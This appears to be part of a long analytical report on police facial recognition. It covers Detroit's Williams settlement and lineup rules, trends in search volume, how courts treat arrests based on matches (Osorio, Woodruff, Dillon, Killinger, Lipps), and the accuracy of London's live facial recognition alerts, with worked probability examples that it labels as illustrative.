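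At the same meeting, Commissioner Linda Bernard asked for the reports to show whether police had requested and obtained a warrant after each search. White said the department could make that change. The Detroit Police Department's April *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) still does not show whether police requested or obtained warrants.

White changed the lineup rules immediately. He banned photographs that came from a face search and ordered officers to run photo lineups "double blind", meaning the officer showing the pictures doesn't know who the suspect is. He also told supervisors to check before any lineup that there was an independent reason to suspect the person. Ten months later, the settlement made all three changes enforceable in court.

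### From request to arrest

Robert Williams had sued the city in April 2021 over his arrest for the watch theft. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 (Ed White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, Associated Press, 2024). It also agreed to follow two detailed directives, one on facial recognition and one on lineups, which are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

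A detective can request a search only for a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion, and must confirm that they have completed the training. An examiner in the Crime Intelligence Unit then records the crime, the pictured person's probable role in it, and the image quality. The examiner must reject an unsuitable image, but the directive sets no minimum standard, such as a number of pixels between the eyes, so the still in Woodruff's case might have passed despite the hat.

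The unit searches a state collection of mugshots, and a supervisor must approve any request for the Michigan State Police to search further. Officials said the state can also search driving licence photographs, according to Ziyad's live notes on a board meeting, *Board of Police Commissioners* (2025). When an examiner finds a lead, a second examiner and a supervisor must both sign off on it. This adds little to the 2023 process, in which three people approved the match to Woodruff. The directive also doesn't require the second examiner to work without knowing the first one's choice. Ziyad notes that examiners receive three days of training.

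The settlement improved the report that goes to the detective. Besides the usual warnings, the report must show the probe image before and after any editing and list whatever makes the image less reliable. It must also give the number and dates of the candidate's other photographs in the database. Such a report could have alerted detectives to the newer photograph of Williams that the search had missed.

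Most of the new protections apply to lineups. Before holding one, police need a supervisor to ensure that there is "an independent basis supported by reliable evidence" that the suspect committed the crime, and a match alone does not count. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which rules out someone like Katherine Johnston, who had only seen a video when she picked Williams. The photographs must date from around the time of the crime, whereas the one of Woodruff was eight years old.

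The lineup also can't include the picture that the search returned. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* describes this as a ban on using "the same photograph". On that reading, police can show the witness a different photograph of the same person, who will still look like the culprit.

The requirement of an independent basis matters much more. In the earlier example of a lineup with a lookalike, a witness's choice raised the chance of guilt only from 50% to 55%. Suppose the supervisor insists on evidence that is ten times as likely to turn up against a guilty suspect as against an innocent one. The chance of guilt is then about 91% before the witness sees anything:

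$$\frac{10}{10+1}\approx 0.91, \qquad \frac{10\times 1.2}{10\times 1.2+1}\approx 0.92$$

The second figure includes the lookalike lineup, which has a likelihood ratio of 60/50, or 1.2. The lineup still adds almost nothing, but the case no longer depends on it.

After the lineup, the detective still needs evidence independent of the match and the witness's choice. Before any arrest or warrant request, the detective's commanding officer and the commanding officer of Investigative Operations must both approve in writing. The lead report must accompany any request for a warrant against the person it names. Prosecutors must also receive the report whenever they file charges in a case that involved a face search at any stage, so defence lawyers may also learn of the search.

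Woodruff's case should have failed these tests twice, before the lineup and again before the arrest.

### Who can enforce the agreement

Any violation of the facial recognition directive counts as major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal. This penalty is a strong deterrent, but it could also make staff reluctant to report a colleague's minor breach. The department reported no searches that violated policy in 2025 or in 2026 up to April 12. That record could result from perfect compliance or from reluctance to report violations.

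A police department can ordinarily change its policies whenever it wants. Under the settlement, Detroit may not weaken the protections it has added since Williams sued, even with the oversight board's approval, and it must send any proposed change to the ACLU of Michigan. The court can enforce these terms for four years from June 28, 2024, so the city will be free to loosen its rules again in the summer of 2028.

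Only the parties to the lawsuit can ask the judge to act on a breach, which in practice means Williams and his lawyers, since the other party is the city. Someone whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2025 would have to bring a separate case. Williams's lawyers would also need to find out about a breach, but the agreement does not require the department to send them or the judge regular reports on arrests.

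### The box marked "Witness Statements"

The two commanding officers record their approval on a form that the settlement requires police to use. Above their signatures, the detective ticks boxes to show what further investigation established probable cause. Five of the boxes are for evidence that doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like: a DNA match, a fingerprint match, and the results of two kinds of warrant for phone data and one for social media. The form also has a box for "Witness Statements", followed by three blank lines marked "Other".

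A detective could tick the form's box for witness statements on the basis of excellent evidence, like the two accounts that named Trinidad in Woodruff's case, but also because the victim picked out Woodruff's photograph. The form doesn't require the detective to record what the witness said, or whether the witness had looked at a photograph first.

The directive still expressly forbids a detective to rely on the lineup alone. The two commanding officers are supposed to catch violations, and a careful one would ask to see the file. But a hurried one might see no problem, because the directive gives "eyewitness testimony" as an example of a method other than facial recognition that can establish probable cause. Replacing the box with two, one for lineups and one for everything else a witness says, would remove most of the ambiguity.

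The supervisor's check before the lineup could be weakened in a similar way. When Chief White announced it in 2023, he said there must be evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", according to Ed White's report. The chief's examples to the board were all ways of ruling people out, such as a suspect having been out of state or being unable to run. Checks like these might have protected Woodruff, who was visibly pregnant, but they would not rule out most innocent adults in Detroit. The settlement requires more, since being in the city and able to run is not reliable evidence that someone committed a carjacking. How much protection the check gives depends on which of the two standards supervisors apply.

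### When the searches fell

Detroit police received 115 requests for searches in 2020, and 60% of them produced a possible match. Searches peaked at 136 in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), a presentation to the oversight board, lists 102 searches for 2023 and 27 for 2024. (BridgeDetroit reports 28 for 2024.) Police ran nine searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023.

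The police department told BridgeDetroit that the policy changes required by the settlement, which it put into effect in August 2024, led to the decrease. Ramis Wadood, one of Williams's lawyers at the ACLU, also credited the stricter policies. But annual totals don't show when the decrease began. The weekly reports give running totals, so subtracting one from the next gives the number of searches police ran in between. The table combines figures from the weekly reports with the department's totals for 2023 and 2024.

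| Period | Searches | Average per month | Events in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 to June 25, 2023 | 69 | 12 | Woodruff's arrest |
| June 26 to October 15, 2023 | 23 | 6 | Her lawsuit and the chief's order on lineups |
| October 16 to December 31, 2023 | 10 | 4 | New search and approval forms |
| January 1 to February 25, 2024 | 6 | 3 | |
| February 26 to December 31, 2024 | 21 | 2 | Settlement and new directives |
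| January 1 to December 28, 2025 | 9 | 0.8 | |
| January 1 to April 12, 2026 | 1 | 0.3 | |

Detroit police ran only one facial recognition search in the first half of October 2023, according to that month's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023). The *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2024) for late February shows six in eight weeks. By then, four months before the settlement took effect, the monthly rate had fallen by about 73% from the first half of 2023.

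So the court's order can't have caused most of the fall in searches, though the lawsuit may have contributed earlier. The judge referred the case for a settlement conference in June 2023, just before searches began to drop, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The department then introduced several of the settlement's eventual terms before it had to. After the settlement, searches fell further and stayed low, which is consistent with the order preventing a return to old practices.

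### Why did detectives stop searching?

Several explanations are plausible, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Detectives became better at judging when a search is worthwhile | A larger share of searches produces a lead, and arrests rest on independent evidence |
| The procedure takes too much effort | Searches fall as the department adds steps, and detectives turn to other tools |
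| Public scrutiny made detectives cautious | Searches fall after bad publicity and recover when attention fades |
| Detectives sent their searches to the state police | The state's records show more searches for Detroit than the city reports |
| There was less violent crime to investigate | Searches fall roughly in line with crime |

Falling crime explains only a little of the drop in searches. According to WDET's *Detroit Evening Report* (2024), non-fatal shootings fell 16% and carjackings fell 33% in 2023. Even if all violent crime had then fallen by a third in each of the next two years, and searches had fallen at the same rate, police would still have run about 45 searches in 2025.

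Publicity fits the timing better, since searches dropped by about half around the time of Woodruff's lawsuit. But the chief changed the lineup rules in the same month, so the dates don't show how much of the drop came from each. Williams's lawsuit in April 2021 is evidence against publicity as the whole explanation, because Detroit police ran more searches that year than in any other. Searches also haven't recovered since 2023, as they might have if publicity alone had caused the drop, although the settlement and the press coverage may have kept public attention on the subject.

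The explanation involving the state police is the easiest to test. The state police run searches for Detroit under an agreement, and Detroit's police department told BridgeDetroit that its reported figures include these searches. If they do, the fall is real. The state police did not answer questions about the agreement, and wanted $1,000 for records of Detroit's requests since 2020. BridgeDetroit had narrowed its request and was still waiting in April 2026. According to Ziyad, the state also supplies the licences that Detroit's own examiners use, so its records may help check those searches too.

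It is harder to tell whether detectives were using better judgement or were put off by a procedure that takes too much effort. The share of searches that produced a lead rose from 39% in 2023 to 56% in 2024, as one would expect if detectives had stopped submitting hopeless images. It then fell to 11% in 2025, when only one of nine searches produced a lead, according to the *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for late December. If the chance of a lead had stayed at its 2023 level, a result that low would happen about 8% of the time, so it could be bad luck. It could also mean that examiners had become stricter, which would be a different kind of improvement.

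The effort explanation seems the strongest, because the new rules greatly reduce what a detective gets from a search.

The new rules can make a facial recognition search less likely to lead to an arrest, so a detective with a promising tip or a licence plate might reasonably skip it. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 searches produce a lead, and witnesses pick the suspect in half of the lineups that follow. Under the old policy, 20 of the searches could end in an arrest. If detectives can find independent evidence against only a quarter of the 40 suspects, the new rules cut that to 10 at most, and each arrest needs more paperwork and two more signatures. Detroit had 566 licence plate readers by April 2025, and these can trace a car's movements around the time of a crime, but no published figures show that detectives switched to them.

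This would not mean the rule had failed, because much of the extra effort goes into finding evidence, which is the rule's purpose, and some of the ten lost arrests would have been of innocent people. Most likely, Woodruff's lawsuit made detectives wary, and the new steps then gave them little reason to go back.

### Fewer searches or better arrests?

No wrongful arrest from a Detroit face search after 2023 has come to light, but that says little about how carefully officers treat a match. In the three years with published totals before the change (2020, 2021 and 2023), police ran 353 searches, and one known wrongful arrest followed. They ran 37 between the start of 2024 and April 12, 2026. If the risk per search had not changed at all, the chance of seeing no wrongful arrest would be:

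$$\left(1-\frac{1}{353}\right)^{37}\approx 0.90$$

Fewer searches protect people even if officers are no more careful. If the risk per search stays constant, cutting searches from 102 a year to nine prevents 91% of the wrongful arrests that result from them. The cut also means losing leads to guilty people. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often facial recognition led to an arrest or conviction, so the number of lost leads is unknown. Victoria Camille, a member of the oversight board, welcomed the decline and called the technology a last resort. Wadood would prefer no searches at all. The state police argue on their website that investigations would be slower and more expensive without the technology.

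The settlement ordered an audit that could show how officers behaved under the old rules. The department had 180 days to review every case from February 2017 to August 10, 2023 in which a lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. For each case, auditors had to determine whether police held a lineup and whether they had independent evidence, and list that evidence in a log. If police had no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor. These records would be close to what is needed to calculate a true compliance rate.

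A police spokesperson confirmed to BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete, but could not immediately provide a summary of its findings. The agreement doesn't require the department to publish them.

Even a published audit would cover only the period before the stricter rules, so a second audit would be needed for the years since. It would be small, because police have obtained only 17 leads since the start of 2024. Under the new directive, any arrest that followed one of those leads should have a signed form on file listing the other evidence. The form also has a box for "denied", so the forms could show whether a commanding officer ever stopped an arrest.

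## What happens in court when police break the rule?

An officer who breaks a lead-only rule violates department policy, but that does not by itself violate the Constitution. Her department can discipline her. The person she arrested will usually need a different argument, because Section 1983, the federal statute under which people sue police officers, covers only violations of federal rights, and no federal right depends on a police manual's rules on face searches.

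The relevant right is the right not to be arrested without probable cause. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Nevada and eight other western states, applied that test in May to a casino whose staff had seized a man for trespassing. If an officer makes an arrest without a warrant, the person arrested has to show that the officer lacked probable cause. If a judge signed a warrant, the officer has a strong defence, since the judge has already decided the question. The person arrested then usually has to show that the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge by stating something false or leaving out something important. To test this, courts strike the false statements from the officer's affidavit, add the missing facts and ask whether the corrected version would still amount to probable cause.

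So whether police followed the policy doesn't settle whether they acted constitutionally. A Detroit detective who requests a face search over a stolen watch breaks the city's current rules, but if she then finds the suspect's fingerprints on the display case, the arrest is probably lawful. A detective elsewhere who adds a lineup identification to a face match complies with a ban on relying on a match alone, but she may still violate the Constitution if she hides from the judge that the suspect was in another state on the day of the crime.

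### Osorio v. Kilmer

The clearest ruling so far comes from the Florence, Kentucky, case mentioned earlier. Police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to his complaint, Florence had a lead-only rule. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

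On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech, citing Reuters, reports that the decision rests on the Constitution, not on Florence's policy. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A detective has to judge probable cause herself rather than adopt the software's answer.

Meredith also found "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. This corrected-affidavit test may matter more in practice than the statement about AI. If a detective writes only that he has identified the suspect, the judge can't tell that the identification came from a face search.

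Kilmer's remaining defence was qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated clearly established rights. An appeals court opinion in *Corrected Appendix* (2025), a Supreme Court filing, describes the test that applies in Florida. Officials must first show they were acting within their authority, and the plaintiff must then show that the immunity doesn't apply.

The outcome often depends on how broadly a court describes the right. Courts established long ago that police need probable cause to arrest someone. But if the court describes a narrower right, such as a right not to be arrested on a face match that an officer has checked by eye, Kilmer could argue that no court had recognised it when he sought the warrant. Meredith denied him immunity, which suggests that he took the broader view.

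The denial applies only to this stage of the case. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true. Kilmer may turn out to have had other evidence, and he can raise immunity again after both sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The ruling also doesn't bind other judges, and a single trial court's decision usually doesn't make a right "clearly established" in later cases against other detectives.

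It also doesn't address the most common problem. The phrase "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion" is close to the wording of a sole-basis ban and has the same weakness, since a detective with a match and a lineup choice has more than that.

### When a witness agrees with the match

Porcha Woodruff's suit against Detroit detective LaShauntia Oliver was that kind of case. The ACLU filed a brief supporting Woodruff in 2024, but she lost without a trial in 2025, when the court granted Oliver summary judgment. A judge grants summary judgment when the evidence would not let a reasonable jury find for the other side.

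Oliver's warrant request left out Woodruff's tattoo. But a corrected request would still have included the victim's identification of Woodruff, and the victim had spent hours with the culprit. Judges have treated eyewitness identifications as good grounds for an arrest since long before face searches existed. The victim may have mistaken a lookalike for the culprit, but this is a statistical objection that a magistrate is unlikely to think of unaided.

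Courts may not enforce a department's stricter rules when an arrested person sues. Detroit's 2024 directive forbids an arrest based only on a facial recognition match and a lineup identification. If a detective made such an arrest today, she could lose her job, and Robert Williams's lawyers could take the city back to court under the settlement. But the person she arrested might still lose a lawsuit for the same reason Woodruff did. A stricter policy forbids more arrests without giving the people arrested more grounds to sue.

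### What Robert Dillon's judge did not hear

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. As in Woodruff's case, a witness picked him from a lineup. Dillon's case may end differently because the officer, Scott O'Connell, allegedly left so much out of his warrant application.

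Jacksonville Beach's lead-only order, in force since 2022, called matches "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely" on the search. In their July 2026 complaint, published by the ACLU, Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably take a photo lineup to be the agency's own determination. If so, O'Connell complied with the order.

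O'Connell sent his request to prosecutors on July 31, 2024, and a judge signed the warrant the next day. The table compares what O'Connell wrote with what Dillon's lawyers say he knew, though they have not yet proved their claims.

| What O'Connell told the judge | What he allegedly left out |
|---|---|
| The photographs revealed a "93% match" to Dillon | They were phone pictures of a screen, and his own department treated matches only as leads |
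| The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from a lineup | She had been busy with her duties and had missed much of what the man did |
| Her description of the suspect was similar to the victim's | She had called him a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away |
| Nothing about Dillon's movements | Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the crime, the day before or the day after |
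| Nothing about Dillon's response | He had denied it by phone and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose |

The manager knew the man by sight because he came in often, and it is hard to see how a man from Fort Myers could have been a regular. Her evidence otherwise looks strong, since she wrote that she was "100% percent sure" and a witness who knows the man by sight is better than most. The judge heard about her choice but not the fact that would have cast doubt on it.

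Invented numbers show how much the missing facts could matter. Start with the 55% chance of guilt after a lookalike lineup, from the earlier example. Suppose that plate readers would have missed both vehicles 30% of the time if Dillon had made the trip, and would always show nothing if he had stayed at home. Suppose also that 1% of the restaurant's regulars live 300 miles away, compared with 40% of the innocent people whom a statewide search might return. The odds of guilt become:

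$$\frac{0.55}{0.45}\times\frac{0.30}{1.00}\times\frac{0.01}{0.40}\approx 0.009$$

That is a chance of just under 1%, which would not amount to probable cause, though 55% probably would. According to the complaint, O'Connell already had both facts, so he did not need to investigate further to find them.

*A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) describes a November 2026 filing in which Dillon's lawyers asked to add information that O'Connell may not have known. The 93% figure came from a patrol officer at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate force, who emailed it without warning that it was only a lead. Three days later, a crime analyst there ran the photograph through several facial recognition programs "with negative results". According to the filing, nobody at the sheriff's office compared the two findings or passed the second one on to Jacksonville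 Beach. Dillon's lawyers believe that the second finding never reached the prosecutors or the judge either.

This complicates the legal test, because O'Connell can't have knowingly concealed a search that nobody told him about, and the people who knew about it didn't write the affidavit. The lawyers have asked to add the new facts and three defendants. The city opposes the request, and Torpey had found no ruling on it by December 2.

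O'Connell could also have obtained a better image to search with. A detective sergeant in Gainesville offered to help identify the man if O'Connell sent a picture "that is not a picture of the screen". According to the filing, O'Connell never sent one.

### When is the city liable?

A city is liable for an officer's violation of someone's rights only if the victim shows that the city's policy, custom or failure to train officers caused it. For a failure to train, the victim must also show that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk. Such cases are hard to win, but the city can't claim qualified immunity.

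Jason Killinger's suit against Reno centers on police training. Facial recognition software at the Peppermill casino misidentified Killinger as somebody else, and Officer Richard Jager arrested him for trespassing even though his valid identification contradicted the match. Jager had no warrant, so there is no affidavit to correct, and the question is whether he had probable cause. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager phoned his sergeant about the conflict and that the sergeant told him to make the arrest.

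Jager has since all but conceded the point. According to Killinger's amended complaint, he testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration, that he had none, and that the arrest should never have happened. He also acknowledged that he had no training on facial recognition, according to the local news outlet This Is Reno (2026). That admission helps Killinger's case against the city. His lawyer's claim that Reno police were making such arrests "on a regular basis" would strengthen it further, because a single untrained officer is weak evidence of deliberate indifference. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, took up the case in September (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit*).

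Dillon's lawyers use the lead-only rule against Jacksonville Beach. They argue that adopting the rule showed the city knew a match could be wrong, but that the city then gave officers no guidance on what evidence to add, whether the image was good enough or what to tell a judge. They also blame the sheriff's office for having no adequate policy on how to send results to other forces. If both claims succeed, a police chief's safest course would be to write a specific rule and train officers to follow it, because neither a vague rule nor the lack of one would offer much protection.

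When several agencies take part in an arrest, each can shift responsibility to another. Jacksonville Beach police responded to Dillon's case by saying that prosecutors decide on every warrant request. The county sheriff, whose office supplied the match, said that if a detective offered him a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The deputy who came to Dillon's door told him, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville."

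Angela Lipps had the same problem across two states. Officers arrested her at home in Tennessee in July 2025, while she was babysitting, on fraud and theft charges from North Dakota. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* recounts that she was jailed for 163 days, in Tennessee until October and then in Fargo until a judge dismissed the charges on December 24. The Tennessee officers were acting on another state's charges and had no reason to examine the evidence, and the Fargo police who had linked her to the crime were in North Dakota. Her suit against Fargo, like Killinger's and Dillon's suits, has not yet led to a ruling on liability.

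### Keeping evidence out of a criminal trial

A person arrested on a bad match can also ask the judge in the criminal case to exclude evidence. Judges can exclude evidence that police obtained by violating the Constitution, which gives officers a reason to obey it even when nobody sues. But here too the violation has to be constitutional, so breaking a lead-only rule is not enough.

A warrant makes evidence harder to exclude. Judges generally admit evidence that officers found while relying in good faith on a warrant, even if the warrant turns out to have lacked probable cause. An officer who misled the judge in the affidavit loses that protection, so the affidavit matters as much in a criminal case as in a lawsuit.

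A defendant usually needs to exclude other evidence more than the match itself, because prosecutors can leave the match out of the trial, as Maryland's law requires, and call the witness who picked the suspect from a lineup. If the face search was lawful, the defence can't argue that the lineup was the product of an illegal search, so it has to challenge the lineup directly. Christopher Gatlin's lawyer did so successfully in St. Louis, where the judge threw out the identification because a detective had steered the witness. If the police had run the lineup properly, the witness might still have picked the lookalike, and the judge would have had much less reason to exclude the identification.

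Defendants also struggle to get the records they would need to challenge a match. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 over a $50 crack cocaine deal, after a search using a poor photograph. The software had rated the match as low-confidence. The analyst who sent Lynch's picture to detectives testified at his trial that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. Detectives later conceded that they never saw the other candidates, according to Dillon's lawyers. Lynch maintained that the match was false and asked for more information about the search, but the court did not give him enough to challenge it.

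Even if Lynch was guilty, the other faces on the list mattered to his defense, because any candidate who looked as similar would have been a possible alternative suspect. Francisco Arteaga faced the same obstacle in his New Jersey robbery case and eventually took a plea.

### Why so few breaches reach a judge

A defendant can challenge a face search only if he knows about it. Lynch knew about the search in his case, but in Miami only 1 in 16 people arrested after a face search learned of it.

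Prosecutors have a constitutional duty to give the defence evidence that could help clear a defendant, including evidence that only the police hold. A second facial recognition search that failed to find him seems to qualify. Yet Dillon's lawyers learned of the negative searches only through his civil suit, about two years after prosecutors dropped the charges. In a model policy, the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet tells police to keep records of every facial recognition examination in line with the rules on exculpatory evidence. Keeping the records makes disclosure possible, but a detective still has to tell the prosecutor that they exist.

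Disclosure can change a judge's decision. In November 2026, an Arizona judge learned that an officer had used an AI tool to write the arrest report on a suspected drunk driver. The judge did not find probable cause and released the suspect, according to *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026). The judge could consider the AI's role only because the report disclosed it. The case did not involve a face match, and other judges may not object to such a report.

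Many of the remaining cases end in guilty pleas. A plea usually prevents the defendant from contesting how police identified them. It also rules out a suit for malicious prosecution, which requires that the criminal case ended in the plaintiff's favour. Dillon and Osorio can sue because prosecutors dropped the charges. An innocent person who pleads guilty and accepts a short sentence to get out of jail generally can't sue unless a court first overturns the conviction.

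Many suits end in settlement. Killinger settled with the casino on undisclosed terms, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. Williams's case produced detailed new rules for Detroit but no verdict on whether the detective had violated his rights. A settlement is often the best result for the victim, but it doesn't set a precedent, which later victims often need to overcome qualified immunity.

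### Would damages change what officers do?

Cities usually pay damages on behalf of their officers. The prospect of damages can therefore make officers more careful only if the city puts some pressure on them through discipline, training or supervision.

The cost to the city may also be small. Suppose police arrest 160 people based only on a match, and ten of them learn of the search, the same 1 in 16 as in Miami. If four of the ten are innocent, sue, and receive $300,000 each, as Williams did, the city pays $1.2 million, or $7,500 per arrest. If everyone learned of the search and the other proportions stayed the same, the cost would be $120,000 per arrest. On these invented figures, a disclosure law would deter as much as multiplying every award by sixteen.

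Damages also depend more on how much the victim suffered than on how careless the officer was. Killinger spent about four hours in custody, while Lipps spent 163 days. Even if the evidence for both arrests was equally poor, Lipps could claim far more money. A department could reasonably conclude that it can afford the damages from an occasional short detention.

Events in Florida support the sceptics. Jacksonville Beach promoted O'Connell to corporal in December 2024, about a month after prosecutors dropped the case against Dillon. The ACLU's complaint alleges that the city did not investigate the arrest, retrain its officers or revise its policy. In March 2026, police relied on the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office's account of an "85% match" and a lineup choice to arrest Jalil Richardson, who had been at work 400 miles away in Charlotte. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job,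 his home and custody of two of his children.

Richardson's arrest shows at most that a dropped prosecution and some bad publicity were not enough to change the sheriff's practices. It isn't proof that lawsuits fail, because Dillon didn't sue until June 2026.

Detroit offers better evidence that suits can work, though not necessarily through damages. Woodruff's suit led the police chief to tighten the lineup rules, and searches fell by about half around the same time. She lost two years later and won no damages from the detective, but by then her suit had probably done more to change police behaviour than many successful ones. Williams's suit, filed in April 2021, did not stop Detroit police from arresting Woodruff in 2023. Its clearest effect came when the city agreed to new rules that a judge could enforce.

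Dillon is asking for something similar. Besides damages, including punitive damages from O'Connell and a sheriff's sergeant, he wants the court to order both forces to adopt written safeguards and train their staff. To win such an order, a plaintiff generally has to show that he is likely to be harmed again, which is difficult for someone who lives 300 miles from the police he is suing. His lawyers say that his photographs are, as far as they know, still in the database, and that every search compares them with another suspect. After a face search, a deputy in his home county has already named him as a suspect in a second case, a bar altercation in April 2023.

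## Does the rule hold when officers must act within seconds?

A detective with a face match can spend weeks looking for other evidence, but an officer beside a street camera may have only until the person walks out of sight. Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist in real time and alerts officers nearby. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that London's Metropolitan Police arrested 962 people after using it between September 2024 and September 2025. The Met is also testing a phone app that lets officers check the face of someone in front of them.

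Speed matters less than it first appears, because the officer only has to decide within seconds whether to approach someone. Once she has approached them, she can usually take a few minutes to find out who they are before deciding whether to make an arrest.

### Judging an alert

The first check on a live alert is a quick human judgement, which British police call adjudication. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the national guidance for England and Wales, defines the terms.

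The software sends an alert only when a face on camera scores above a threshold against someone on the watchlist. An engagement officer then decides whether to approach the person, with help from the system's operator if necessary. She should consider anything about the person that could affect the result, such as a head covering or a lowered face, as well as the algorithm and conditions such as glare or rain. She may decide not to approach. (The UK's Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* uses the same definition of adjudication.)

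Britain's Surveillance Camera Code calls for "human intervention before decisions are taken that affect an individual adversely", as quoted in the Metropolitan Police's *Freedom of information request reference no*. A lead-only rule requires further evidence, but this provision only requires a person to be involved. An officer can comply just by comparing the passer-by with the watchlist photograph. Unlike an examiner with a grainy still, she can see the person's height, build and any scars.

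### How much is an alert worth?

The Met's cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts. Officers arrested none of the ten people wrongly flagged. They didn't stop four of them, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Even if we count only the alerts that led to the 962 arrests as correct, about 99% of alerts were correct, compared with a one-in-six chance in the earlier example of a database search. Unlike a detective's search, a live system has a high threshold, a limited watchlist and a fresh image of someone standing nearby.

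South West Londoner reports that, according to deployment records, the false alert rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. These figures appear to be shares of all alerts, which is the measure an officer needs when deciding whether to trust an alert. The Met's own, much lower figure of 0.0003% is a share of all faces scanned.

An error rate of 0.56% means that about one alert in 180 is wrong. An officer who approached everyone the software flagged would nearly always have the right person, and she might work many shifts before seeing a mistake. Adjudication is therefore hard to do well, because she has little reason to expect an error and little practice in spotting one. The Met's figures suggest that adjudication prevented at most four of ten possible mistaken stops, since an officer may also fail to stop someone because she loses sight of them. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable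 rate.

The count also depends partly on the judgement it is supposed to measure. Under the national definitions, an alert is false if the operator decides that the faces differ, even if nobody speaks to the person. If the operator wrongly dismisses a wanted man, the error is counted as a false alert by the software. Police can measure how many people the software itself misses by putting officers on a test watchlist and sending them past the camera.

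An alert's reliability also varies from place to place. A British Transport Police trial scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. False matches were about as rare as the Met's, but at the Met's rate of arrests per face scanned, the trial would have produced about 160 arrests. Where few wanted people pass the camera, a larger share of alerts will be false even if the software works equally well. So an officer at a railway station can't assume her alerts are as reliable as those on a high street.

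Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten unrelated false alerts about 5% of the time if that share were half, but only about 0.04% of the time if it were a quarter.

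Adjudication can't correct every imbalance, because officers review only the people the software flags, and a missed face produces no alert. Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after a study it had commissioned found significantly different results for Black people. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a threshold that prevented false identifications of Black people, the system more often missed wanted people who were not Black.

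### When does a stop need more than a match?

A stop usually harms an innocent person much less than an arrest does, so it is reasonable to allow stops on weaker evidence. US law lets officers briefly detain someone on reasonable suspicion but requires probable cause, a higher standard, for an arrest. In England, an officer can ask anyone questions without suspecting them of anything, and the person can usually walk away. To arrest someone without a warrant, the officer generally needs reasonable grounds to suspect an offence.

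If 99% of alerts are correct, an alert seems a good enough reason to approach someone. A lead from a detective's search is much weaker, and the NYPD's policy doesn't allow even a stop based on a match alone. The two rules are compatible because "match" covers evidence of very different strength.

The evidence needed for an arrest is different too. After a robbery, a match is supposed to help show who committed the crime. When a court has already issued a warrant for someone on a watchlist, the officer mainly needs to know whether the person in front of her is the one named in the warrant. She doesn't need phone records or DNA results for that, and she can get some of the most useful evidence on the spot.

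| What the officer learns | How much it adds to the alert |
|---|---|
| The person looks like the watchlist photograph | Little, because the software chose the person for that resemblance |
| The person won't answer questions | Little, because innocent people may also object to being stopped |
| The person gives the wanted person's name and date of birth | A great deal, unless the officer has already mentioned them |
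| The person has identity documents in another name | Counts against the alert, especially if there are several |
| The person's fingerprints match the wanted person's | Nearly settles who the person is |

None of this shows that the person belonged on the watchlist. If police had listed a man because an earlier face search wrongly linked him to a robbery, his fingerprints would only confirm that they had found the man they listed. Miami police made the same kind of mistake when they arrested Jason Vernau, a bank customer whom they had correctly identified but who was innocent.

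Confirming who someone is may not justify an arrest either. Watchlists can also include people who must obey court-imposed conditions, such as some sex offenders. To arrest them, an officer needs evidence that they have broken a condition. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the BBC that most of the people the Met's system flagged were not wanted for arrest.

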